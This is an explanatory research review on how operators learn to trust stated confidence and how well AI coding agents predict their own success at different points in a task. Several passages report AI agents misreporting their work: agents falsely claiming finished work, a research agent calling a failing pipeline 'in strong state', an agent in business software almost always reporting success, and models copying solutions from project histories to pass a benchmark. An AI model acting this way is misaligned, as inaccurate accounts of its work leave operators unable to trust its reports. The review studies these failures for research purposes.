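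An operator may be less forgiving if she discovers that an agent hid a failure. Robinette and colleagues cite an investment game by Schweitzer and colleagues in which people forgave a partner's honest mistake after a promise to do better, but didn't forgive deliberate deception. That experiment involved human partners, and people may judge machines differently. If they react the same way, an agent that falsely claims to have finished its work will have more trouble regaining the operator's trust than one that admits the failure.

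## How quickly and how accurately do people learn what a system's confidence is worth?

Operators can learn how much to trust a system's reports by comparing them with how the tasks turned out. But even a perfect learner would need to see more tasks than many operators do, and people learn less evenly.

### An ideal learner

Suppose a robot reports 90% confidence before some of its tasks. The operator thinks it equally likely that these tasks succeed 90% of the time or only 70% of the time, and can judge only by the outcomes. Each success favours 90% by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Each failure favours 70% by a factor of 0.3/0.1, or 3, so one failure outweighs four successes.

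Because these factors multiply, it is easier to add their natural logarithms, which measure evidence in units called *nats*. Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20, or about 3.00 nats. The average evidence from each task depends on the true success rate:

- If it is 70%: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154 nats
- If it is 90%: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.226 − 0.110 = 0.116 nats

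Dividing 3.00 by these figures gives about 20 tasks if the true rate is 70% and about 26 if it is 90%. An unlucky operator will need more: if the true rate is 70%, the evidence after 20 tasks reaches 20 to 1 only about 58% of the time, and about 11% of the time the outcomes still favour 90%.

The number of tasks also depends on how far apart the two possibilities are:

| Possible success rates | Tasks needed if the lower rate is true | Tasks needed if the higher rate is true |
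|---|---|---|
| 50% or 90% | 6 | 8 |
| 70% or 90% | 20 | 26 |
| 80% or 90% | 67 | 82 |
| 80% or 99% | 7 | 17 |

An operator can discover gross overconfidence within a week or two of ordinary use, but may never discover that a robot succeeds at only 80% of the tasks to which it gives 90% confidence. Only tasks with the same stated confidence count as evidence of what that number is worth, so if the robot gives 90% to a quarter of its tasks, she will have to watch about 80 tasks to see 20 of them.

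Extra reports within a task don't help people learn faster what a robot's confidence is worth, because they add no extra outcomes. Suppose the robot reports 90% before it sets off, 85% halfway and 40% near the end, and then fails. The operator has one failure to compare with all three figures. If the robot makes ten reports in each of 20 tasks, she gets 200 reports but only 20 outcomes. Extra reports do help when each is about a stage with its own result. If the robot gives its chance of getting through each door, the operator can compare each figure with whether it got through that door.

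Another reason later reports could be easier to check is that informative reports often move towards 0% or 100% as a task nears its end, and errors in extreme reports show up sooner. In the last row of the table, a single failure is 20 times as likely if the true success rate is 80% as it is if the rate is 99%.

### Learning from confidence figures

People can learn how far to trust a system's stated confidence within a few dozen trials when it separates right answers from wrong ones very sharply. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge an AI's answers from its stated confidence. Participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's answer as to which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They marked each answer correct or wrong and found out at once whether their judgement was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so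 participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

Each participant did this 50 times with one of four versions of the AI. Every version was right half the time, so guessing would have given 50%. The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly:

| AI's stated confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
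| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People who worked with the overconfident AI started worse but caught up completely. However, their task was much easier than telling whether 90% means 90% or 70%. The distributions in the paper imply that the overconfident AI was right about 23% of the time when it reported 70% and about 96% when it reported 80%. Participants only had to learn where between 70% and 80% to start accepting its answers. Someone who already knew that point could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Few real systems separate their successes and failures so well, and few operators get immediate feedback on every task.

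Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence, c, into their own estimate, v, that its answer is right:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is the weight she gives to differences in stated confidence. A person with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every figure at face value. The average starting values were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so a new user with these values reads 10% as 29%, 50% as 65% and 90% as 89%. After each answer, the person changes b and w in proportion to the difference between the outcome and her estimate.

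Suppose she starts from those averages and has a learning rate of 0.1, and the AI gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence. Her reading of the next 90% report drops from 89% to 83%. Her reading of a 50% report also drops, from 65% to 62%, while her reading of a 10% report rises from 29% to 36%, because she now gives less weight to all the figures. Applying each lesson to every figure is much faster than learning about each figure separately. But it works badly if the system is overconfident only in certain reports, since she will then start to doubt the accurate ones too.

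The reversed AI was hardest to learn. In that group, 44% of people still judged 60% or fewer of the answers correctly over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. The model suggests that these people had mostly stopped paying attention to the confidence figures. They had noticed that high confidence didn't mean the AI was right, but hadn't worked out that it meant the AI was wrong. An operator who stops paying attention to a misleading display in this way may miss useful information.

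### How trust settles

When a system doesn't report its confidence, the operator has to learn a single overall success rate. *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017) followed this process in 21 people, who used four automatic monitors that checked drinking glasses for faults with accuracies of 100%, 90%, 80% and 70%. They did 30 trials with each monitor, saw the true condition of the glass every time, and then rated their trust. Everyone began with the 100% accurate monitor and used the others in random order.

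Trust in the perfect monitor reached its maximum after 13 trials. For the 90% and 80% monitors, it settled after 20 to 25 trials, and for the 70% monitor after about 26. Average trust at the end closely matched the monitors' accuracy, with a correlation of 0.9996.

That correlation uses only four averages, and it overstates how much any one participant could have known. An 80% monitor makes six mistakes in 30 trials on average, but a participant could easily see four or eight. Even an ideal learner would need at least 67 trials to tell 80% from 90%. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2018) report in *Do I Trust a Machine?* that final trust did not differ significantly between the 100% and 90% monitors, or between the 90% and 80% ones. The group's average was accurate partly because individual errors cancelled out.

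Trust in the 70% monitor fell to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, and participants began to override it. They had no other information about the glass, so overriding it was disuse. Always following the monitor makes 70% of decisions correct, while overriding it at random one time in five makes 62% correct. Participants had learned that the monitor was the least reliable of the four, but not that it was still better than guessing.

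Failures changed trust much more than successes did. One failure lowered it by 0.17, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58, while five successes in a row raised it by only about 0.21. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a failure is stronger evidence when success is expected. The accelerating loss is harder to justify if the monitor's accuracy is fixed, since someone keeping a running average would lose less trust with each further failure. But participants may have suspected that the monitor had broken. A monitor that is right 80% of the time fails on any given three trials in a row less than 1% of the time, so a real operator should also consider whether it has broken.

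Giving failures too much weight can leave trust permanently too low. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust as α / (α + β). Each success adds a fixed amount, w<sub>s</sub>, to α, and each failure adds w<sub>f</sub> to β. With a robot that succeeds at a constant rate r, trust eventually settles at:

trust = r × w<sub>s</sub> / (r × w<sub>s</sub> + (1 − r) × w<sub>f</sub>)

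If the two weights are equal, trust settles at the robot's success rate, r. The paper illustrates the model with weights of 20 for successes and 50 for failures, which make trust settle at 0.78 for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time and at 0.48 for one that succeeds 70% of the time. More experience won't correct the error, because each new failure also counts too much.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each did 100 trials with simulated drones. Its predictions of their reported trust had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guo and Yang also found three types of people, whom they call Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers, so an average learning curve will describe some operators badly. A trust rating also isn't quite an estimate of the success rate. Someone who reports trust of 0.78 may still know that the robot succeeds nine times in ten.

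### A bad start

Early evidence can have a lasting effect, as Desai and colleagues found when a robot failed early in a run. An online experiment tested whether trust recovers when a poor system gradually improves. Its 98 participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, with advice from an automated aid. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

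Trust fell from beginning to end in both groups, including the one whose aid had improved to perfect accuracy. That group's own answers still became more accurate, which suggests they were using the aid's advice. In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid whose accuracy started at 70% and reached 100% in the fourth block. Their trust rose with its accuracy and then levelled off.

Participants never found out whether the aid's advice was right, so the result doesn't show that a bad start ruins trust permanently. The colours were split 51 to 49 and the image was visible for just over a second, so they had little chance of noticing that the aid had improved. The people who started with the 70% aid also trusted it less in the first block than the others trusted the 50% aid. The groups therefore differed in how their trust changed later, and that difference might have been smaller if participants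 had seen the outcomes. Still, many operators get no more feedback than this, and they can't be expected to notice that an update has improved the system.

### The cost of confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied the damage done by errors in an AI's stated confidence. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then saw the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

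In the control group, the AI was right 70% of the time and its confidence was informative throughout. A second group saw ten normal questions, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more normal questions. This group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. A third group saw five right answers with low confidence instead, and its bets fell less than the second group's.

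After the bad stretch, people won an average of 4.0 cents per question if the AI had been confidently wrong and 4.2 cents if it had been right but unconfident, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group. Underconfidence reduced trust less than overconfidence did, but it reduced earnings nearly as much.

The team also varied the number of confidently wrong answers. The table shows judgements and bets after question 40, when the AI had been behaving normally for at least 20 questions, along with total winnings from about question 19 onwards:

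| Confidently wrong answers | Correct judgements | Average bet | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 88% | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 82% | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 90% | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 86% | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 84% | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

After five errors, people's judgements had almost recovered but their bets had not. A correct bet won as much as a wrong one lost, so someone who is right 90% of the time gains 0.8 cents on average for every cent she bets. If people bet the same amount whether they were right or wrong, about four fifths of the late loss in the five-error group came from betting less, and only one fifth from worse judgement. They could tell fairly well when the AI was right but hesitated to act on it. (The team's main comparison found a larger gap in correct judgements, 78% against 89%, so the recovery may be less complete than the table suggests.)

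Caution was justified at first. In the normal questions, every answer with confidence above 55% was right. A participant would have seen about five of these before the bad stretch, so after five confident errors, only about half of the high-confidence answers she had seen were right. By the end, about 29 of 34 were right, or 85%. An operator who was still as cautious by then would be giving too much weight to the bad stretch, unless she had reason to think the fault might return.

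In a further experiment, distrust spread from one subject to the other. The AI was confidently wrong only about mathematics or only about trivia, but people lowered their bets on both. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the subject it had got wrong and by 0.53 cents on the other. If a robot overestimates its ability to open doors, its operator may therefore also start to doubt its accurate reports about climbing stairs.

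### Faster decisions, not always better ones

A confidence display can also affect how long each decision takes. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues measured this with 130 people who checked an AI's labels on animal photographs. Each screen showed 15 photographs for 18 seconds. Ten had correct labels and a green border for high confidence. The other five had a yellow border for low confidence and wrong labels, which participants had to correct.

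Half the participants saw wrong labels on cats and dogs, which the AI had supposedly learned to recognise. The rest saw them on squirrels and other small mammals, which it had not been trained to classify. The second group rated their understanding of how the AI worked higher, at 3.18 out of 5 against 2.85. They also corrected labels faster, in 9.1 seconds against 9.6, but corrected fewer of them, 4.25 out of 5 against 4.57.

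Participants didn't rate the AI as more capable, however, or feel more willing to rely on it. Harris and colleagues suggest that people who understood why the AI was unsure may have become complacent, though they add that the difference in performance was small and could be spurious. Statistically, that difference is the strongest of the three results. With six outcomes, a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.008, which the performance result meets (p = 0.001) but the results for understanding (0.039) and speed (0.026) do not. The difference in performance could also have arisen because the two groups saw different photographs and had to choose different corrections.

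The borders were perfectly informative, so participants didn't need to check any photograph with a green border. Some noticed this but still checked them all. One wrote that the AI only made mistakes when it lacked confidence, "but I still didn't trust it". As with the bets, people didn't always use a signal after learning what it meant.

In an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, 23 participants worked with AIs that labelled either 14 or 10 of 15 photographs correctly and used borders to mark either one or five as low confidence. When the AI made five mistakes, people left significantly more errors uncorrected if it marked only one photograph than if it marked five. They also took longest with the inaccurate AI that marked only one. However, the clear difference in time was between accurate and inaccurate AIs, so the experiment doesn't establish that the extra warnings saved time.

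### Comparing reports at different times

No experiment appears to have compared confidence reports before, during and after the same task. Conlon and colleagues tested before-task reports in their grid world, and McGuirl and Sarter tested reports during flight, but their tasks and measures differed too much for a comparison of the results to show which timing works better.

The closest direct comparison concerns explanations instead of confidence. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) put 32 people in a simulated self-driving car. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, each with three unexpected events. In one drive, the car gave no explanation. In another, it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, for example "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead." In a third, it explained each action within a second after taking it. In the last, it announced an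 action and asked for permission seven seconds later.

People trusted the car more when it explained its actions beforehand than when it explained them afterwards (p = 0.018) or not at all (p = 0.013). With the two timings combined, trust was no higher than with no explanation. Timing made no significant difference to anxiety or mental workload. Asking for permission didn't raise trust ratings, and participants thought the car that asked was less intelligent than the one that only explained what it was about to do.

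This is good evidence that timing can affect trust, but it doesn't show that earlier explanations make trust more accurate. The car always acted reasonably, so any increase in trust looked like an improvement. A car that gave equally smooth explanations before bad decisions might have gained trust too. The events also differed between drives, which may account for part of the difference in trust. For example, the car met an abruptly stopped truck in the drive with explanations afterwards, and an oversized vehicle in the drive with explanations beforehand.

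The "before" explanations were during-task reports, because the person had already handed over the driving when the car explained its next manoeuvre. Each explanation gave her seven seconds to prepare for something unexpected. She could use a forecast before the trip to choose another car, but not to learn why this one was about to stop.

To separate the effect of timing from that of the information's quality, an experiment would have to show some people the same figure at different times. Real reports usually become more accurate as a task goes on, and that could explain why people judged the system better with later reports, if they did. The experiment would also have to show every group the outcome of every task. Otherwise, people who got reports before the task would turn down tasks with low forecasts and have fewer outcomes to learn from. With five levels of confidence and about 20 tasks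 at each, every participant would need to complete about 100 tasks, more than three times as many as people did with each of the monitors for drinking glasses.

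## At what point in a task do AI agents judge themselves best?

In tests on programming tasks, some AI models judge themselves better after finishing than before starting, but others do no better or get worse. Nearly all overestimate their chances of success throughout. The tests give only weak support to the expectation that an agent's estimates improve as it gains evidence about its work.

### Before, during and after the same task

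Kaddour, Patel and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), using 100 tasks picked at random from SWE-bench Pro, a *benchmark* (standard set of test problems) drawn from the history of real software projects. The agent gets a project's code and a description of a fault or missing feature, then writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The attempt counts as a success if the changed program passes tests the agent hasn't seen.

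OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. For each attempt, a separate copy of the same model estimated the working copy's chance of success. This estimator could read files but not run code. Before the task, it had only the task description and the project. After 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it also read the record of the attempt so far. Once the task was over, it saw the finished patch.

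The table gives the average estimate at each point, with the AUROC in brackets. Some of the averages come from adding the paper's overconfidence figures to the success rates.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the task | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| Estimate at 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
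| Estimate at 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Estimate at 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Estimate after the task | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the task, when asked to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

After the task, the average estimate was too high by 38 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Codex, 55 for Gemini and 34 for Opus. Across all models and methods, the estimators put the chance of success at 70% or more for 62% of the failures, but below 30% for only 11% of the successes. An operator would have done better to assume a 50% chance of success for every task. That gives a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), while the estimates made before the task, after it and after a search for bugs scored between 0.26 and 0.77.

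The AUROC was higher before the task than after it for all three models, even though the estimator had less information beforehand. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the estimator from the difficulty of the task. In one example, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimator first estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal option. After seeing a neat patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

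The evidence for this pattern is weak. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Opus, they run from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 after. None of the differences is statistically significant. If the errors at the two points are independent, these intervals imply that a study would need about 900 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one for Opus, and nearly 4,000 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Kaddour and colleagues point out that the earlier estimate did better for all three models, but if timing had no effect, three independent comparisons would all come out that way one time in eight. These comparisons weren't independent, because the models attempted the same tasks. The results suggest only that seeing the finished patch didn't produce a large improvement.

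### Doubts during the task

Average confidence fell as the attempts went on, most of all for Opus, which dropped from 58% to 17%. It fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, and at each point the average estimates for the two groups were within 5 percentage points of each other. A falling estimate would therefore not have helped an operator decide which attempts to stop. For Opus, larger drops were weakly linked to success, with confidence falling by 46 points in successful attempts and 38 in failed ones. An operator who stopped the Opus attempts that lost the most confidence would have stopped slightly too many that were going to succeed.

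Gemini was the exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64. It had only 22 successes, so this could be chance.

The falling estimates did improve calibration. GPT-5.2-Codex had an expected calibration error of 0.19 at the 75% point, compared with 0.35 before the task and 0.42 after it. Opus had an error of 0.19 at the halfway point, compared with 0.38 before and 0.37 after. Both 0.19 figures are lower than the paper's best after-task results, so by this measure the two models judged themselves best partway through the task. They did so only because they became less confident overall, which brought estimates that had been far too high closer to the success rate. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53, so they were little more useful for choosing between attempts than those of a robot that reports 35% before every building.

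### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told the after-task estimator to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. This lowered the estimates for all three models. The share of failed tasks that the estimator gave at least a 70% chance fell from 72% to 45%. The extra checking raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

In one example, an agent had to make a library catalogue's search results include a certain identifier, and its one-line patch failed. The ordinary estimator had given the patch an 85% chance of success because the change looked sensible. The estimator that looked for bugs had given it 25%, after tracing the data further and finding that another part of the program would drop the identifier from the results.

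A lower estimate can mean that the search found a real problem or only that the instruction made the estimator more pessimistic. If the search is finding real problems, estimates should fall more on patches that failed than on patches that passed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by 12 points on patches that failed and 11 on those that passed, so the search added pessimism but no useful information. The gap was larger for Gemini (18 points and 5) and Opus (16 and 8), but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

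If pessimism is all that an instruction adds, arithmetic can supply it more cheaply. *Platt scaling* passes every estimate, s, through a single curve:

corrected estimate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

Engineers choose a and b to fit past outcomes. Applying the fitted curve to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary after-task estimates reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while asking for bugs reduced it only to 0.30. The 0.01 is less impressive than it looks, because the paper doesn't mention testing the curve on tasks other than those used to fit it, and stating 35% for every task would have had an error of zero. The curve also leaves the order of the estimates unchanged as long as a is positive, so the AUROC stays at 0.58.

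Second opinions from other models weren't a good safeguard either. Before the task, all three models' estimates fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. When the models looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Faults in the benchmark

Some of the recorded failures may have been good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports an audit of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Experienced software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249, or 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole benchmark, judged 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable.

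Many of the broken tasks have tests that are too strict. A test may require a particular name for part of the program that the description never mentions. An estimator that gives 90% to a correct patch will appear overconfident when such a test rejects it. Other tests are too lenient and pass incomplete work. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, OpenAI's human reviewers most often chose lenient tests as the main fault.

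The audit doesn't identify which of the experiment's 100 tasks were broken, but simple arithmetic can put a limit on the size of the effect. Suppose 34 were broken and the tests failed the agents on all of them. The middle column below assumes that agents actually solved the broken tasks as often as the sound ones, and the next column assumes that they solved every broken task.

| Model | Recorded success | Solved broken tasks as often as sound ones | Solved every broken task | After-task estimate |
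|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 53% | 69% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 41% | 61% | 61% |

Overconfidence would disappear for Opus, and nearly disappear for GPT-5.2-Codex, only if the agents had solved every broken task, which is very unlikely. Agents that solved at most 35 of the 66 sound tasks would have to have solved all 34 broken ones, many of which have misleading or incomplete instructions. Even the middle column is generous, because it assumes that the agents passed no broken tasks. OpenAI reports that frontier models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks, which is more than the share that its reviewers did not find broken. So at least 8% of the public tasks must be both broken and passed by some current model. Even with the middle column's figures, the after-task estimates would be too high by 20 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and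 Opus, and by 44 for Gemini.

Wrongly recorded failures also make discrimination look worse. If they make up a share f of all recorded failures, and the estimator rates them like other good patches, then:

recorded AUROC = (1 − f) × true AUROC + f × 0.5

In the middle scenario, f is about 0.28 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.19 for Opus. The corrected AUROC would be 0.67 before the task and 0.61 after it for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 0.67 before and 0.56 after for Opus. These values are better than the recorded ones but still weak, and the benchmark's faults don't explain why the later estimates weren't better than the earlier ones.

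Some successes are doubtful too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A copied patch passes the tests but is weak evidence of how the agent would do on new work.

### When the working agent rates itself

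The estimators in this experiment hadn't done the work. After the task, they saw the patch but not the commands that had failed or the solutions the agent had abandoned. The agent that did the work has that history, which might make it a better judge or might make it stick to its own mistakes.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, several of them from 2024, attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an earlier benchmark of the same kind. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command. After every call, it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its patch.

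For four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off), the final estimates separated successes from failures significantly better than the first ones. The other six showed no clear improvement. The first estimate came after one tool call, when the agent had seen very little, so it was almost a before-task report. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

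The AUROC of Anthropic's Sonnet models instead rose in the early steps, then fell below its starting value. Barkan and colleagues explain that these models quickly became confident on tasks they would solve, and more slowly became confident on tasks they would fail. Suppose an agent's confidence after five calls is around 80% on the first kind of task and 60% on the second. After 40 calls it might be 92% and 90%, which gives the operator little basis for telling them apart. Several Sonnet models did better again when asked to reflect on the patch they had submitted, so for them it was better to ask just after the work than late in it.

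This rising confidence contrasts with the falling estimates in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. The difference may come from who gave the estimate. A fresh copy of Opus was reading unfinished work it had not done, and had been prompted to consider signs of confusion, while the Sonnet models were describing work they were still doing. But the models and tasks also differed, so a proper test would compare estimates from the working agent and a fresh copy of it on the same attempts.

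Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test by Kaddour and colleagues with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini rated the other model's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. All four averages were well above the success rates.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether experiencing failure makes a model's before-task estimates more useful. Each model received nine offers of short programming jobs in a row. It could refuse any offer, but if it accepted, it gained $1 for completing the job and lost $1 for failing. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. Accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the jobs it could do would earn 50 cents per offer. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many jobs as before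 and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose.

Sonnet had become more cautious, but no better at distinguishing jobs it could do from jobs it couldn't. Its AUROC hadn't improved, and its stated confidence was still too high. Greater caution let it act on a distinction it could already make, much as the operator of the overconfident robot B could avoid the robot's failures by sending it only when it reported 95%.

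### Training an agent to predict the outcome

Asking at a different moment may not help much if a model has never learned to predict how a long task will end. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to teach this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. At each step, the model chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The training used the Brier reward to score each stated confidence against the attempt's final result.

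The main test used ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. In each training round, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks. Hathidara trained four versions of the agent with slightly different confidence rewards and a control version that earned a reward only for writing its confidence in the required form.

After training, the agents' expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but most of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Their average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts ran longer, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful ones. An agent that always gave that share of steps as its confidence would have had a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the trained agents.

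The figures for the first three steps give better evidence of learning. AUROC for those steps rose from 0.69 before training to between 0.74 and 0.79 after it. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% came from successful attempts, compared with 49% before training. The control version didn't improve significantly on either measure. Task success stayed at about 20% in every version, so the agents didn't gain accuracy by attempting less.

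These gains could mean that the agent had learned to recognise hard tasks or to tell when an attempt was going badly. To separate the two, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The AUROC was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 after it, with no significant improvement in any version. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so the test could have missed a moderate gain.

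Results from the first step support the idea that the agent learned which tasks are hard. At that point it has had no response to its actions, and every attempt at a task begins in the same situation. The AUROC of its confidence still rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, first-step confidence was no better than guessing.

Results from TextWorld, a collection of text adventure games, aren't good evidence that the confidence reward taught the agent to spot a failing attempt early on. On the same tasks, the AUROC for the first three steps, which measures how well the agent told good attempts from bad ones, was 0.07 higher after training than before. But the trained agent still scored only 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, and the control version scored 0.52.

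Results from recorded attempts need a similar check. Training raised the AUROC of the agent's confidence from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85, depending on the environment. However, a formula that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79–0.86. Step count helps predict failure because successful attempts end sooner, so late steps belong mostly to failed ones. When Hathidara removed the influence of step number and output length, the trained agent's confidence still scored 0.63–0.81, compared with about 0.5 before training, so the agent had learned something beyond how long the attempt had lasted.

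An agent that knows only which tasks are hard can give its operator a useful report before a task. It can't tell her which of two attempts at the same task to stop, and its reports during the task may add little to the first one. The operator may also be able to get this information without asking the agent. Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit (2026), in *Agent psychometrics*, predict an agent's success on programming tasks from features of the task, the agent's language model, and its scaffold, the software that lets the model act as an agent. Some of the task features come from the tests and the correct solution, which an operator usually won't have before the work starts.

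*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes another method that doesn't rely on what the agent reports. A simple statistical model reads the agent's internal state at each action and uses the average to predict whether the attempt succeeded. Comparing attempts at the same task matters here too, because the agent's internal state also depends on the task.

### Research tasks that run for hours

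Attempts in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment lasted about 15 minutes at most. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents much longer tasks. They took five machine-learning problems from recent conference papers, removed each paper's solution and supplied the older methods it had improved on. An agent based on GPT-5 then had up to 12 hours to find a better method. It beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs.

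In another run, the agent had to improve how a program learns to control simulated bodies, and the researchers gave it a hint about the missing solution. More than 5,000 messages in, when the scores were near zero, it predicted that they should improve substantially. Later it wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when the average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the older method. Each optimistic statement followed a code change or the launch of a new job, not a test result.

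Another agent, running on Opus 4.5, kept waiting for a training job that had crashed. It checked the job's log at least six times over eight hours and found it unchanged each time. The agent noticed that the log had stopped at 12:57 but assumed the computer was buffering the output.

These cases don't measure how well the agents judged themselves. The statements contain no probabilities, and Garikaparthi and colleagues picked them from more than 35 runs without counting how often agents made similar statements when the work was going well. But the cases do show how an agent can receive more information for hours without improving its estimate, because it checks whether a process is running, which shows only that the work has started, and not whether the results are improving. The agents could run the grading program themselves at any time.

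*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) offers a similar explanation for why an agent working in business software almost always reported success. Mistakes in its code produced error messages, but poor business decisions usually didn't. As the error messages disappeared, the work looked better to the agent whether or not it met the user's needs. An agent's later estimates are more likely to be accurate when it has seen evidence that could have shown its result to be wrong.

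### Newer models

None of the models named in these studies was released after the middle of 2026, and no published test seems to have collected a newer model's estimates before, during and after the same tasks. Success rates have changed a great deal in the meantime. OpenAI reports that frontier models' pass rate on the public SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though the benchmark's faults affect both figures.

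An agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks can't be overconfident by more than 20 percentage points, even if it states 100% every time. Overconfidence will therefore shrink as agents improve, even if they get no better at judging themselves. Discrimination doesn't improve automatically. An agent that states 95% for every task has an AUROC of 0.5, however often it succeeds.

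## What must a confidence signal be like for a non-expert to use it?

A non-expert usually has only the stated confidence to go on, whereas an engineer who knows that an agent states 95% for every task can ignore or replace the figure. The non-expert can use the figure if it is higher for tasks that will succeed than for tasks that will fail, matches how often such tasks succeed, and refers to the result she cares about. She also has to be able to read it quickly, while she can still act on it, and know what to do when it is low. The evidence on these requirements is uneven, and some of it contradicts them.

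### A signal that follows the real difficulty

People like to see a system's confidence even when it doesn't make them trust the system more. In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021) had 74 people, mostly students, check an image classifier's labels for 160 photographs. Half the labels were wrong, and the researchers had cropped and blurred half the photographs to make the labels harder to check. Participants saw only the label for 40 photographs, but for the other 120 they also saw the classifier's confidence as a red, yellow or green label, a percentage, or a bar graph of the five most probable labels.

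Only 7% of participants liked the version without confidence information best. But average trust was 45% without that information and between 45% and 47% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

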